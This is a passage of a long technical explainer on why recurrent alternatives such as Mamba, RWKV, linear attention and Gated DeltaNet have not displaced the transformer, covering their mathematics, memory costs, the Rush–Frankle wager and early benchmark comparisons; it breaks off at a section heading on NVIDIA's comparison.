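# Why Mamba, RWKV and linear attention did not replace the transformer, and what that implies for interpretable models

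## The transformer, its rivals and what replacement would mean

The transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly every large language model whose maker has published how it works. A team at Google introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), describing it as "based solely on attention mechanisms". It did not use recurrence, the step-by-step updating of a memory that most earlier language networks relied on. It outscored the best earlier systems on two translation tasks and took much less time to train.

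The computation that attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. Since about 2020, several groups have tried to bring back recurrence in a form that modern hardware can train quickly. A recurrent layer compresses everything earlier in the text into a state of fixed size. The best-known designs are Mamba, a state-space model (a recurrent network derived from the linear dynamical systems used in control engineering); RWKV, an open-source project; and linear attention, which removes one operation from standard attention so that it can be run as a recurrence. Pure models, whose token-mixing layers are all recurrent, have come close to transformers of similar size on many tests, but none leads the field. Since late 2025, however, some large laboratories have trained hybrid models, in which about one token-mixing layer in four uses attention and the rest are recurrent. It is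 therefore not clear that the rivals have failed.

### Attention and what it costs

A language model works on tokens, short strings that are often a word or a piece of one. It represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. For example, the vector for "it" can pick up information from the noun it refers to only in the attention part. The rivals replace the attention part and keep most of the rest.

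From each token's vector the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, by multiplying it with three matrices that training has fixed. To update token $i$, the layer takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every token up to and including $i$, and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

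$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For a whole text at once, people write this computation as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt d)\,V$, leaving implicit the rule that no token draws on later ones. This is full attention, in which every token has direct access to every earlier one, however far back.

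In a talk published by Latent Space (2024), Dan Fu of Together AI described attention as "kind of a brute forcing" of the problem, since a model that processes a book compares every word in it with every other word. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons in each attention operation. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about five billion, so a text a hundred times as long needs ten thousand times as many comparisons. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a blog post, Duman Keles and colleagues proved that the computation must grow at least quadratically with the length of the text, however attention is programmed, unless a foundational conjecture in complexity theory is false. A method whose computation grows more slowly must therefore compute something other than full attention, and the question is how much is lost as a result.

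### Training, prefill and decoding

During training, a model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, while an optimisation algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers in its matrices) to make the correct token more probable. Because the training text already exists, a transformer can process all positions of a passage in parallel. A standard recurrent network must finish one token before starting the next, which leaves most of a modern chip idle, though newer recurrent designs can avoid this.

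A transformer answers a user in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Those keys and values never change, so the software stores them in a KV cache.

With the cache, the model avoids recomputing old keys and values, but it must still compare each new query with every stored key, because the softmax is non-linear and needs all the scores, according to lecture slides from the University of British Columbia. The work for one new token therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text so far, and the work for the whole text grows with the square of its length. In training, FlashAttention, a widely used program for running attention on graphics processors, reduces memory use from quadratic to linear in the length of the text, but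 the number of arithmetic operations remains quadratic.

The cache also takes up memory. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* puts it at roughly 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters and a text of one million tokens. The figure is second-hand, but a calculation for Meta's Llama 3 70B gives a similar result. Each of the model's 80 layers stores 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value of every token. At two bytes per number, this comes to about 328 kilobytes per token, or 328 gigabytes for a million tokens. One user's conversation of that length would fill the memory of about four 80-gigabyte processors. A recurrent layer's state is small and stays the same size however long the text is, which is most of its commercial appeal.

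Researchers usually compare architectures first by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a uniform guess among ten tokens. Benchmarks are fixed sets of scored tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems. Two models with equal perplexity can score quite differently on a benchmark that depends on one exact phrase from far back in a document.

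In a mixture-of-experts model, many parallel feed-forward networks ("experts") replace the usual one, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation but doesn't change how information moves between tokens, so it works equally well with attention and with recurrent layers. Jamba, a 2024 hybrid that interleaves attention and Mamba layers, uses this design.

### Three explanations

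Lock-in, merit and absorption could each explain why the transformer stayed, even if its rivals came close in quality and cost less to run on long texts. These explanations predict different results when somebody spends a lot of money on a rival design.

Lock-in, an idea from economics, has the longest history. Paul David argued in 1985, in "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY", that the standard keyboard survived because typists learned the layout that offices owned and offices bought the layout that typists knew, even though a faster layout, Dvorak's, was available. W. Brian Arthur modeled the mechanism in 1989. In his model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Some prefer A and some prefer B, but each also benefits from earlier adopters of the technology they choose. For a person who prefers A, the benefit is $a+r\,n_A$ from choosing A and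 $b+r\,n_B$ from choosing B, where $a>b$, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, and $r$ is the benefit each one adds. This person switches to B once its lead, $n_B-n_A$, exceeds $(a-b)/r$, and from then on everyone chooses B. A corresponding threshold applies to A's lead. The lead changes at random until it crosses one of these thresholds, which happens with probability one. The order of early arrivals therefore decides which technology takes the whole market, and the model doesn't guarantee that it is the better one.

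Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech and the company Hugging Face, described a similar loop in a podcast interview with Potts (2022). Because the transformer works now, engineers build it into the hardware, which makes it more dominant and alternatives harder to explore. Rush added that laboratories training very large models must plan years ahead, collect the computing power and build the systems, so they will not risk many major changes even if a better architecture exists. If lock-in is the main reason the transformer has not been replaced, rivals that match or beat it in fair tests should go unused, and any change should start with newcomers who have invested little in it.

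Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected to this line of argument. In "The Fable of the Keys" (1990) they argued that the keyboard evidence was weak, because the wartime Navy trials that favoured Dvorak's layout had serious flaws and a government test in the 1950s gave no reason to retrain typists. In 1995 they developed the general point that lock-in is an economic failure only if a better option was available, people knew it was better, and the gain exceeded the cost of switching. When all three conditions hold, somebody can make money by arranging the switch. The objection is strong here, since a laboratory that could serve users equally well with a fraction of the memory would save a great deal. But it assumes that people can know the rival is as good. For language models the only convincing test may be a full-scale training run, and the laboratory that pays for it bears the whole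 loss if the rival turns out to be worse. Laboratories could therefore stay locked in to the transformer even if each is making a sensible decision.

The simpler explanation is that the transformer won on merit, since its rivals perform worse where it matters. Fu recalled that with the linear attention of 2020, good quality was hard to get and naive implementations ran slower in practice than the attention they were meant to speed up. Later designs fixed much of this, but a fixed-size state cannot hold everything in a text of unlimited length, so the design itself should cause some loss on long documents. If merit explains the outcome, well-funded attempts should keep falling short in the same places, and extra money and tuning should narrow the gap only slowly.

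Merit and lock-in are hard to tell apart, because measured quality depends partly on past effort. Engineers have spent years tuning transformers, including their learning rates, initialisation and software for particular chips. A rival that scores slightly lower after a fraction of that work may be a worse design, or it may only need more tuning. Jonathan Frankle, the other party to the wager described below, discussed this problem in an interview, *Jonathan Frankle on Why New Model Architectures are Unlikely* (Effron, 2024). According to a machine-written summary on TubeGraph, he wondered whether transformers are inherently superior to LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language processing before 2017, or whether researchers simply put their effort into transformers. In Arthur's model, any comparison made today is between $a+r\,n_A$ and $b+r\,n_B$, whereas a comparison of merit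 alone would be between $a$ and $b$.

Absorption means that laboratories take the useful part of a rival architecture, its way of combining information across long texts with little compute, and put it inside an otherwise unchanged network. Displacement, by contrast, means that a new architecture replaces the transformer outright. Under absorption, we would expect hybrids to outperform both pure transformers and pure rivals for the same compute, the share of attention layers to fall without reaching zero, and researchers to disagree about what to call the resulting models.

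### The Rush–Frankle wager

That argument is the subject of a bet about the state of the field on 1 January 2027. Rush put up a small website for the bet in early March 2022, judging by the creation date of the code repository (srush 2022, *transformers-bet*). His opponent is Frankle, whom he described as a Harvard professor and who by 2024 was chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on the bet, reproduces the proposition that on that date "a Transformer-like model" will still "hold the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing. Frankle took the yes side against Rush.

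Rush told Potts that the immediate cause of the bet was S4, an early state-space model that was doing well on various tasks. He also wanted to believe that someone in a laboratory with a small budget could still come up with something radically new. By October 2022, seven months after the website went up, he expected to lose because of how laboratories behave, and he called the wager a bet on "the sociology of science" as much as on language processing. In the abstract of a later MLSys talk, *Do we need Attention?*, he described it as an "off-hand wager" and still treated as open whether attention is central to the success of pretrained models. According to the TubeGraph summary, Frankle remained confident in 2024. He thought successful architectures tend to get simpler over time, and he called the idea that something would suddenly eclipse the transformer "ahistorical". Hybrids don't fit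 well with his claim about simplicity, since they add a second kind of layer.

The bet's terms are vague. One trader on Manifold complained that the linked page has no actual details, and the bet defines neither "Transformer-like" nor "most benchmarked tasks". Potts asked whether a diffusion model, which generates its output by removing noise in steps, would count as something new if it consisted mostly of transformer blocks. Rush wasn't sure and said he would have to talk to Frankle. A Manifold participant reported that Rush had said mixture-of-experts models count as transformers as long as the experts are transformers. Another asked about hybrids like Jamba, which are now the case that matters, but as of April 2026 the market page showed no ruling on them from either bettor.

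People who needed a definition of "transformer" have had to write their own, and they disagree. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, describes a network that dispenses with recurrence entirely, so by its wording a hybrid is not a transformer. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a prediction market about artificial general intelligence, counts a model as a transformer if attention layers, including linear attention, do the majority of the mixing between tokens. A hybrid with three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer therefore qualifies. The same hybrid with Mamba layers in place of linear attention probably doesn't, though the two kinds of layer compute closely related recurrences. "Majority" is also ambiguous, because only a quarter of the layers in such a hybrid use full attention, but on a long enough text they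 perform most of the arithmetic. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* instead treats "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" as a different architecture, though mixture-of-experts doesn't count as one.

Ties are a further problem. The creator of the Manifold market *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* promised that if the result was too close to call, the market would resolve in the transformer's favour, because nothing had clearly surpassed it. That is a reasonable rule for a market, but it counts a challenger that roughly matches the transformer as having lost.

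Forecasts do not settle the matter either. The Manifold market on the wager itself stood at 64% for the transformer in April 2026. A 2024 Metaculus question by the users will_aldred and elifland, which asks whether transformers will still lead on most language-processing tests, has the same end date. Its forecast rose from 72% to 98% in the year or so to November 2025. Only 19 people had forecast on it by then, and Manifold traders stake play money, so neither number is strong evidence. The wager's looser wording, "Transformer-like", drew the lower probability, which is odd because one would expect the reverse if traders were mainly worried about hybrids.

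It may also be that nobody outside a few companies can tell who won. When Fu wanted an example of what attention does to a whole book, he first named Google's Gemini, then switched to Meta's Llama because "we don't necessarily know" Gemini's architecture. If the leading models on 1 January 2027 come from companies that keep their designs private, Rush and Frankle will have to settle their bet using what those companies choose to disclose.

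## How recurrent layers do the work of attention

A transformer must keep every earlier key because the softmax works on each query–key score separately. Linear attention removes the softmax, so the sum over earlier tokens fits in a table of fixed size. State-space models, which came from control engineering, use almost the same table, and the two lines of work have largely merged since 2024. Recurrent layers now differ mostly in how they update the table: how fast old contents fade, whether a new entry replaces an old one or is added to it, and how much of this depends on the current token.

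### Linear attention

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, pointed out that attention does not need the softmax's exponential, since any non-negative score would also give a proper weighted average (RNNs are recurrent neural networks). They chose a score that splits into a part from the query and a part from the key, $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function that turns a vector into one with positive entries:

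$$o_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i}\big(\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)\big)\,v_j}{\sum_{j\le i}\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)}$$

The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside both sums:

$$o_i=\frac{S_i^\top\phi(q_i)}{z_i\cdot\phi(q_i)},\qquad S_i=\sum_{j\le i}\phi(k_j)\,v_j^\top,\qquad z_i=\sum_{j\le i}\phi(k_j)$$

Each term $\phi(k_j)v_j^\top$ is an outer product, a table with a row for each entry of $\phi(k_j)$, a column for each entry of $v_j$, and the product of the two entries in each cell. The layer's state, $S_i$, is the sum of these tables, and the layer uses the vector $z_i$ to make the weights sum to one. Neither $S_i$ nor $z_i$ depends on the query, so the layer can update both at each token, with $S_i=S_{i-1}+\phi(k_i)v_i^\top$ for the state, and then discard the token.

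For example, suppose $\phi$ leaves vectors unchanged, one token has key (1, 0) and value 5, and the next has key (0, 1) and value 7. The state is then a column holding 5 and 7. The query (1, 0) returns 5 and the query (0, 1) returns 7, although the layer no longer stores either token.

Linear attention computes something different from softmax attention. To reproduce the exponential exactly, the feature map $\phi$ would need infinitely many entries. A score based on the squared dot product has an exact finite $\phi$, but it needs $d^2$ entries for a key of length $d$, so it saves computation only on texts longer than about $d^2$ tokens. Katharopoulos and colleagues used a simple function, $\mathrm{elu}(x)+1$, which stays positive and has as many entries as the key. The main loss is sharpness, so linear attention blends tokens where the softmax would mostly pick out one. For example, scores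 of 10 and 5 become weights of 0.993 and 0.007 under the softmax, but 0.67 and 0.33 if the layer only divides by the total.

In training, chips can compute these running sums for all positions in parallel. A naive program would store the state after every token to compute gradients (the adjustments that training makes to the parameters), which would multiply the memory it needs. Katharopoulos and colleagues avoided this by deriving gradients that are themselves running sums. In decoding, each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. They reported predictions up to 4,000 times faster than a transformer's on very long sequences. This probably overstates the advantage, because they describe a transformer whose computation per step grows with the square of the length so far, which is true only without a KV cache. They tested the method on image generation and speech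 recognition, so the paper did not show how well it would handle text.

### State-space models: S4 and Mamba

A state-space model describes a quantity that changes continuously under the influence of an input. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, introduced the version that became known as S4. It has an input signal $x$, a hidden state $h$ of $N$ numbers, an output $y$, and three learned matrices:

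$$h'(t)=A\,h(t)+B\,x(t),\qquad y(t)=C\,h(t)$$

The matrix $A$ governs how the state changes without input, $B$ how the input enters, and $C$ how the output reads the state. Tokens arrive one at a time, so the layer converts the equation into steps of size $\Delta$:

$$h_t=\bar A\,h_{t-1}+\bar B\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t$$

Fixed formulas turn $A$, $B$ and $\Delta$ into $\bar A$ and $\bar B$. Each entry of a token's vector, called a channel, has its own small system of this kind, and a linear layer then mixes the channels.

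Most choices of $A$ work badly, because repeated multiplication by $\bar A$ makes old inputs vanish or explode. S4 starts from the HiPPO matrix, which earlier work derived so that the state would summarise the whole input so far. Gu and colleagues note that replacing a random matrix with this one raised an earlier state-space layer's accuracy from 60% to 98% at classifying images of handwritten digits, read one pixel at a time.

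Training uses a different form of the same calculation. Writing out the recurrence step by step gives

$$y_t=C\bar B\,x_t+C\bar A\bar B\,x_{t-1}+C\bar A^2\bar B\,x_{t-2}+\dots$$

so the weight of an earlier input depends only on its distance. This is a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform can compute for all positions in parallel, with work that grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. The expensive part was finding the weights themselves, which takes one multiplication by an $N\times N$ matrix for every position. S4 rewrites $A$ as a well-behaved matrix plus a small correction, and this made its training steps up to 30 times faster than its predecessor's, with up to 400 times less memory. For decoding, the same trained layer switches back to the recurrence, which costs a fixed amount of work for each token.

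S4's convolution weights earlier tokens only by their distance, which is a weakness on text, where a word's importance also depends on which word it is. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) showed this with a task in which a model must reproduce a few meaningful tokens scattered at random among filler. A network with S4 layers scored 18.3%. Making the layer's parameters depend on the current token, with the rest of the network unchanged, raised the score to 97.0%.

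Mamba computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ afresh from each token's vector, while $A$ stays fixed and diagonal. Gu and Dao consider $\Delta_t$ the main source of the improvement. Since the state shrinks by the factor $\exp(\Delta_t A)$, in which $A$ is negative, a large step wipes out most of the old state and gives the current token a large weight, while a small step leaves the state almost as it was. For a state of one number with $A=-1$ and $B=1$, the layer reduces to

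$$g_t=\sigma(w\cdot x_t+b),\qquad h_t=(1-g_t)\,h_{t-1}+g_t\,x_t$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With $g_t$ near 0 the layer skips a filler word such as "um". With $g_t$ near 1 it clears the state, which is useful where two unrelated documents meet in the training data. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM had used gates like this for decades, and Gu and Dao derived them from the step size of a continuous system.

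Because the weights now depend on the tokens, Mamba can't use the convolution and trains with a parallel scan instead. The scan works because two updates in a row, $h\mapsto a_1h+b_1$ and then $h\mapsto a_2h+b_2$, equal one update of the same form, $h\mapsto a_2a_1h+(a_2b_1+b_2)$. A processor can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and cover 1,024 tokens in about 20 rounds (ten to merge and ten to fill in the intermediate states) instead of 1,024 consecutive steps. The total work still grows in proportion to the length of the text. Gu and Dao also kept the full state, which is $N$ times larger than the layer's input, in the chip's small, fast memory, and recomputed intermediate states when they needed them for gradients. However, a scan doesn't use the matrix-multiplication units that make graphics processors fast.

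### RWKV and its contemporaries

RWKV takes a shorter route to a recurrence by dropping the match between query and key. In RWKV-4, the 2023 version that made the project widely known, each channel has a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, both single numbers, and a learned decay rate $w>0$. The layer keeps two running sums:

$$a_t=e^{-w}a_{t-1}+e^{k_t}v_t,\qquad b_t=e^{-w}b_{t-1}+e^{k_t}$$

Apart from a separate constant for the current token, the output is the ratio $a_t/b_t$ multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. The ratio is a weighted average of past values, where each token's weight is its importance $e^{k_j}$ times a penalty for its age. Gu and Dao describe the mechanism as a ratio of two state-space models. The current token can scale the average up or down through the gate, but unlike a query in attention, it cannot change which earlier tokens dominate. Because the decay is constant, a scan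 can compute both sums for all positions at once in training, and decoding needs only the latest value of each. Later versions of RWKV have a matrix-shaped state and a decay that depends on the token, both of which this version lacks. RWKV-7 (2025) uses a generalised form of the delta rule described below.

RetNet (2023) is linear attention with a fixed decay, and it can be trained in a form that resembles ordinary attention. Hyena (2023) keeps the global convolution of S4 but uses a small neural network to generate the weights. xLSTM (2024) adds exponential gates to the LSTM, along with a matrix-shaped memory that works much like linear attention with decay.

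### Mamba-2: a state-space model as linear attention

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, showed that a slightly simplified Mamba layer and a slightly extended linear attention are the same computation. They simplified Mamba in two ways. One number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 replaces the separate decay rates within the state, and groups of 64 or 128 channels share one system. Such a group corresponds to a head in a transformer, where each layer splits its queries, keys and values into several shorter sets and runs attention on each set separately. The state of a head is then a table, and its update is

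$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_t^\top q_t$$

The token-dependent vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$ of Mamba have become the key and the query, and the layer's input has become the value. With $\alpha_t=1$ for every token, this is linear attention without its normaliser. Writing out the recurrence gives the attention-like form:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}(\alpha_i\alpha_{i-1}\cdots\alpha_{j+1})\,(q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

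A token's weight is its match with the query times all the decay factors since it appeared. If every $\alpha$ is 0.9, a token ten places back keeps about 35% of its original weight. If one token in between has an $\alpha$ near zero, the tokens before it get almost no weight.

Dao and Gu used the equivalence to speed up training. Their algorithm cuts the text into chunks, computes the attention-like form with matrix multiplications within each chunk, and passes on the state between chunks. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey of links between control theory and language models, describes this as splitting the table of attention weights into diagonal and off-diagonal blocks. For a text of 16,384 tokens in chunks of 64, the diagonal blocks contain 256 times fewer entries than the full table. In Dao and Gu's measurements, their program was two to eight times faster than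 Mamba's scan, with room for a state eight times larger. It became faster than an optimised program for softmax attention at about 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at 16,000.

The title *Transformers are SSMs* is broader than the result. Dao and Gu add in a footnote that the connection holds only for certain kinds of attention. State-space layers still lack the softmax, and a theorem in the same paper limits the weights they can produce. In a layer's weight table, any rectangular block that links later tokens to earlier ones has a rank (the number of independent patterns it contains) no greater than the state size $N$. Suppose a head has to copy 1,000 random tokens in order. Each output position must put all its weight on a different earlier position, so the relevant block is a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, which has rank 1,000. A state-space head with $N=128$ can't produce it. A softmax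 head with keys of the same length can come very close, because the exponential can turn a low-rank table of scores into a full-rank one. A network with many recurrent heads and layers can hold more than a single head, but its capacity is still finite.

### Mamba-3

Mamba-2 was designed for fast training. By 2026 laboratories were using a much larger share of their computing to generate text, and Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) redesigned the layer for decoding in *Mamba-3*. They acknowledged that Mamba-2 had given up some expressive power for training speed, and made three changes to recover that power.

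They began with the formula that turns the continuous equation into steps. Mamba and Mamba-2 treat the input as constant over each step. Mamba-3 blends the inputs at both ends of the step, in a proportion $\lambda_t$ that depends on the token:

$$h_t=\alpha_t h_{t-1}+(1-\lambda_t)\,\Delta_t\,\alpha_t\,B_{t-1}x_{t-1}+\lambda_t\,\Delta_t\,B_t x_t$$

With $\lambda_t=1$ the formula reduces to Mamba-2. In numerical analysis the blend is a more accurate approximation when $\lambda_t$ is close to one half, but the layer performed best when Lahoti and colleagues did not enforce that condition. The gain therefore seems to come more from letting each update use two tokens than from a more accurate approximation. With the new formula and small learned offsets to $B$ and $C$, the layer no longer needed the short convolution that most recurrent designs place before the recurrence.

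Lahoti and colleagues also let the state rotate in Mamba-3. In Mamba-2, the old state can only shrink, because $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1. This rules out some very simple tasks, such as parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A rotating state can solve parity by making a half turn for every 1 and staying put for every 0. After the string 1, 0, 1, 1, it has made three half turns and points backwards, which means odd. Mathematically, the state becomes complex-valued, and the rotation can be done with little computation by rotating the equivalents of queries and keys. Mamba-3 solved parity perfectly in their tests, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. Parity is the simplest case of state tracking, which models also need for tasks such as following the value of a variable through a program.

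The last change uses arithmetic capacity that Mamba-2 leaves idle during decoding, when the chip spends most of its time moving the state in and out of memory. Mamba-2 performs about 2.5 arithmetic operations for each byte moved, whereas an Nvidia H100 processor can perform about 295 in a matrix multiplication. Mamba-3 can write four key–value pairs per token into the state instead of one, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic without enlarging the state. In one configuration, this lengthened a decoding step from 0.156 to 0.179 milliseconds. Training already keeps the arithmetic units busy, so the extra work slows training.

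### The delta rule

All the layers so far add each new value to the state without replacing any value already stored under the same key. Suppose a text gives a quantity the value 1 and later corrects it to 3, and the layer stores both values under the same key, a unit vector $k$. In additive linear attention without the normaliser, the state is $k\cdot1+k\cdot3$, and a query equal to $k$ returns 4 instead of 3. With the normaliser, it returns the average, 2. Mamba-2 reduces the error by decaying the old state, so with $\alpha=0.5$ the query returns 3.5. Returning exactly 3 would require $\alpha=0$, which would also erase everything else in the state.

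The delta rule instead corrects the stored value. The layer reads what the state already holds under the key, subtracts it from the new value, and writes only the difference. If the state holds 1 under $k$ and a 3 arrives for the same key, the layer adds the difference, 2, to get 3. A query equal to $k$ now reads back 3, and values stored under keys orthogonal to $k$ do not change.

Gated DeltaNet (GDN) combines the delta rule with a decay. Alibaba uses it in its Qwen models, and Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) sets out the steps. The layer fades the state by a factor $\alpha_t$, computes the error $e_t=v_t-\alpha_tS_{t-1}^\top k_t$, and writes the error under the key with a strength $\beta_t$. In one line,

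$$S_t=\beta_t\,k_t v_t^\top+(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,\alpha_t S_{t-1}$$

Both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ depend on the token and lie between 0 and 1. The factor $I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top$ erases everything stored in the direction of $k_t$ when $\beta_t=1$, and half of it when $\beta_t=0.5$. The example above used $\beta=1$ and no decay. With $\beta=0.5$ instead, the layer would store 0.5 after the first write and 1.75 after the second, so $\beta_t$ sets how much weight the new value gets. Scaling every key to length one keeps the factor from removing more than was stored.

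The rule works exactly only when keys are identical or at right angles. Suppose the layer stores the value 1 under $k_1$ and then 3 under $k_2$, with $k_1\cdot k_2=0.5$ and again no decay. Just before the second write, a query equal to $k_2$ would read 0.5, so the layer writes the difference, 2.5, and $k_2$ then reads back 3. But this write also changes the value read back for $k_1$ from 1 to $1+0.5\times2.5=2.25$. A 128-dimensional space has at most 128 directions at right angles to each other, so a head with 128-dimensional keys can keep at most 128 arbitrary associations without interference, which is another form of the rank limit in the previous example.

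Like Mamba-2, standard GDN has trouble with parity because its update can shrink a stored value but cannot flip its sign. If $\beta_t$ can reach 2, the erasing factor can become a reflection, which turns a stored 1 into −1. A GDN variant with this wider range also solved parity in tests by Lahoti and colleagues.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, published a variant in October 2025 under the name Kimi Delta Attention:

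$$S_t=(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a vector with one decay factor for each row of the state, whereas GDN has a single factor for the whole head. A token can therefore decay some rows quickly and leave others almost untouched, so a head can hold both short-lived and long-lived information. If all the entries of $\alpha_t$ are equal, the formula reduces to GDN's.

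The delta rule is harder to train in parallel than plain decay, since each write depends on what the earlier writes left behind. A parallel scan would have to merge a full $d\times d$ matrix for every token. Songlin Yang and colleagues removed this obstacle in 2024 with a compact way of multiplying such matrices, borrowed from numerical linear algebra. The idea is easiest to see without decay. Within a chunk that begins with the state $S_0$, the errors satisfy

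$$e_t=v_t-S_0^\top k_t-\sum_{s<t}\beta_s\,(k_s\cdot k_t)\,e_s$$

where the sum runs over earlier tokens in the same chunk. The chip computes all the dot products between keys in the chunk with one matrix multiplication, solves this small triangular system for the errors, and obtains the state at the end of the chunk as $S_0+\sum_s\beta_sk_se_s^\top$. It then hands that state to the next chunk. Decay adds fading factors to the dot products (one for each entry of the key in Kimi's version) and leaves the procedure otherwise the same.

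### What a fixed state saves

For one head with keys and values of length 128, the recurrent state is a 128 × 128 table of 16,384 numbers. An uncompressed KV cache adds 256 numbers for every token, 128 for the key and 128 for the value. After 64 tokens the two are the same size, and from then on the cache is larger. At 100,000 tokens the cache holds 25.6 million numbers, about 1,560 times as many as the state.

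Many transformers let several heads share keys and values, which shrinks the cache and raises the number of tokens after which a recurrent layer needs less memory. Each layer of Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads of length 128 but stores only 2,048 numbers per token. A recurrent layer with 64 heads of that size would hold about a million numbers, so it would need less memory only after 512 tokens. The states of 80 such layers would take up about 168 megabytes at any length, compared with about 328 gigabytes for Llama 3 70B's cache at a million tokens.

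The table below lists the computation per token and the memory needed for decoding. $T$ is the length of the text, $t$ the number of tokens so far, $d$ the length of a key or value, and $N$ the number of state entries per channel.

| Layer | How it trains in parallel | Work per token, training and prefill | Work per token, decoding | Memory in decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | matrix multiplication over all pairs of tokens | grows with $T$ | grows with $t$ | $2d$ numbers per head for every token |
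| Linear attention | running sum | about $d^2$ per head | about $d^2$ per head | $d^2+d$ per head |
| S4 | convolution by Fourier transform | about $\log T$ per channel | about $N$ per channel | $N$ per channel |
| Mamba | parallel scan | about $N$ per channel | about $N$ per channel | $N$ per channel |
| RWKV-4 | scan with fixed decay | constant per channel | constant per channel | a few numbers per channel |
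| Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 | matrix multiplication in chunks, state between chunks | constant for a given state and chunk size | about $N$ per channel | $N$ per channel |
| GDN and Kimi Delta Attention | triangular system in chunks, state between chunks | constant for a given state and chunk size | about $d^2$ per head | $d^2$ per head |

A GDN head does the same amount of arithmetic for each token however long the text is, but that amount can be large. To decode one token, a head of dimension 128 scales down its state, reads it to compute the error, writes to it and reads it again for the output, which takes about $4\times128^2=65{,}536$ multiplications. A softmax head needs about 256 multiplications for every earlier token, so GDN does less arithmetic only when the text is longer than 256 tokens.

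The blog post *Mamba-3 Part 1*, by the model's designers, gives timings for a single H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, processing 128 texts at once. For a prompt of 512 tokens, prefill took 0.26 seconds with a transformer and 0.51 seconds with a GDN model. At 16,384 tokens it took 12.2 and 16.2 seconds. The recurrent models were slower in prefill at every length tested, though the relative gap narrowed as the prompts grew. The comparison slightly favours the transformer, labelled Llama-3.2-1B, because it is smaller than the recurrent models, which have 1.5 billion parameters.

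The ranking reverses in decoding, where the GDN model is faster. With a 16,384-token prompt and the same number of tokens generated, the full run took the transformer 976 seconds and the GDN model 146. Excluding prefill, the average decoding step took the GDN model about 7.9 milliseconds at both 512 and 16,384 tokens, while the transformer's average rose from about 8 to about 59. Part of that rise may come from memory limits rather than arithmetic. By the end of the longest run, the transformer's cache for all 128 texts would take up about 137 gigabytes, far more than the processor's memory, so the serving program could not have kept every text's cache there at once.

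## Where near-parity held and where it broke

Since 2023, the developers of pure recurrent models have reported results equal to those of transformers of the same size. Nearly all of these models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and most of the tests do not require a model to reproduce an exact string from earlier in its input. On tests that do, pure recurrent models have usually done worse than transformers, including in comparisons run by their own developers.

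### The first claims

The largest of Gu and Dao's 2023 Mamba models had 2.8 billion parameters. The closest baseline was Pythia, a family of transformers from the research group EleutherAI. Both families were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, with the same tokenizer. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) noted that Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity than a Pythia model of similar size, so it at least matched Pythia on the usual first measure. They then gave both families an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. Once the book had 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat the largest Mamba model, which is nearly seven times its size.

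The RWKV project compared its models with published ones. Eagle 7B, an RWKV-5 model from January 2024, was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. According to the developers' description on OpenRouter's *RWKV v5* (2024), it beat every model in its class on multilingual tests. In English it roughly matched MPT-7B, a transformer trained on one trillion tokens, and approached Falcon and Llama 2, which were trained on 1.5 and 2 trillion. But each of these models was trained on different text, so nobody can tell how much of any difference came from the architecture.

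### NVIDIA's controlled comparison

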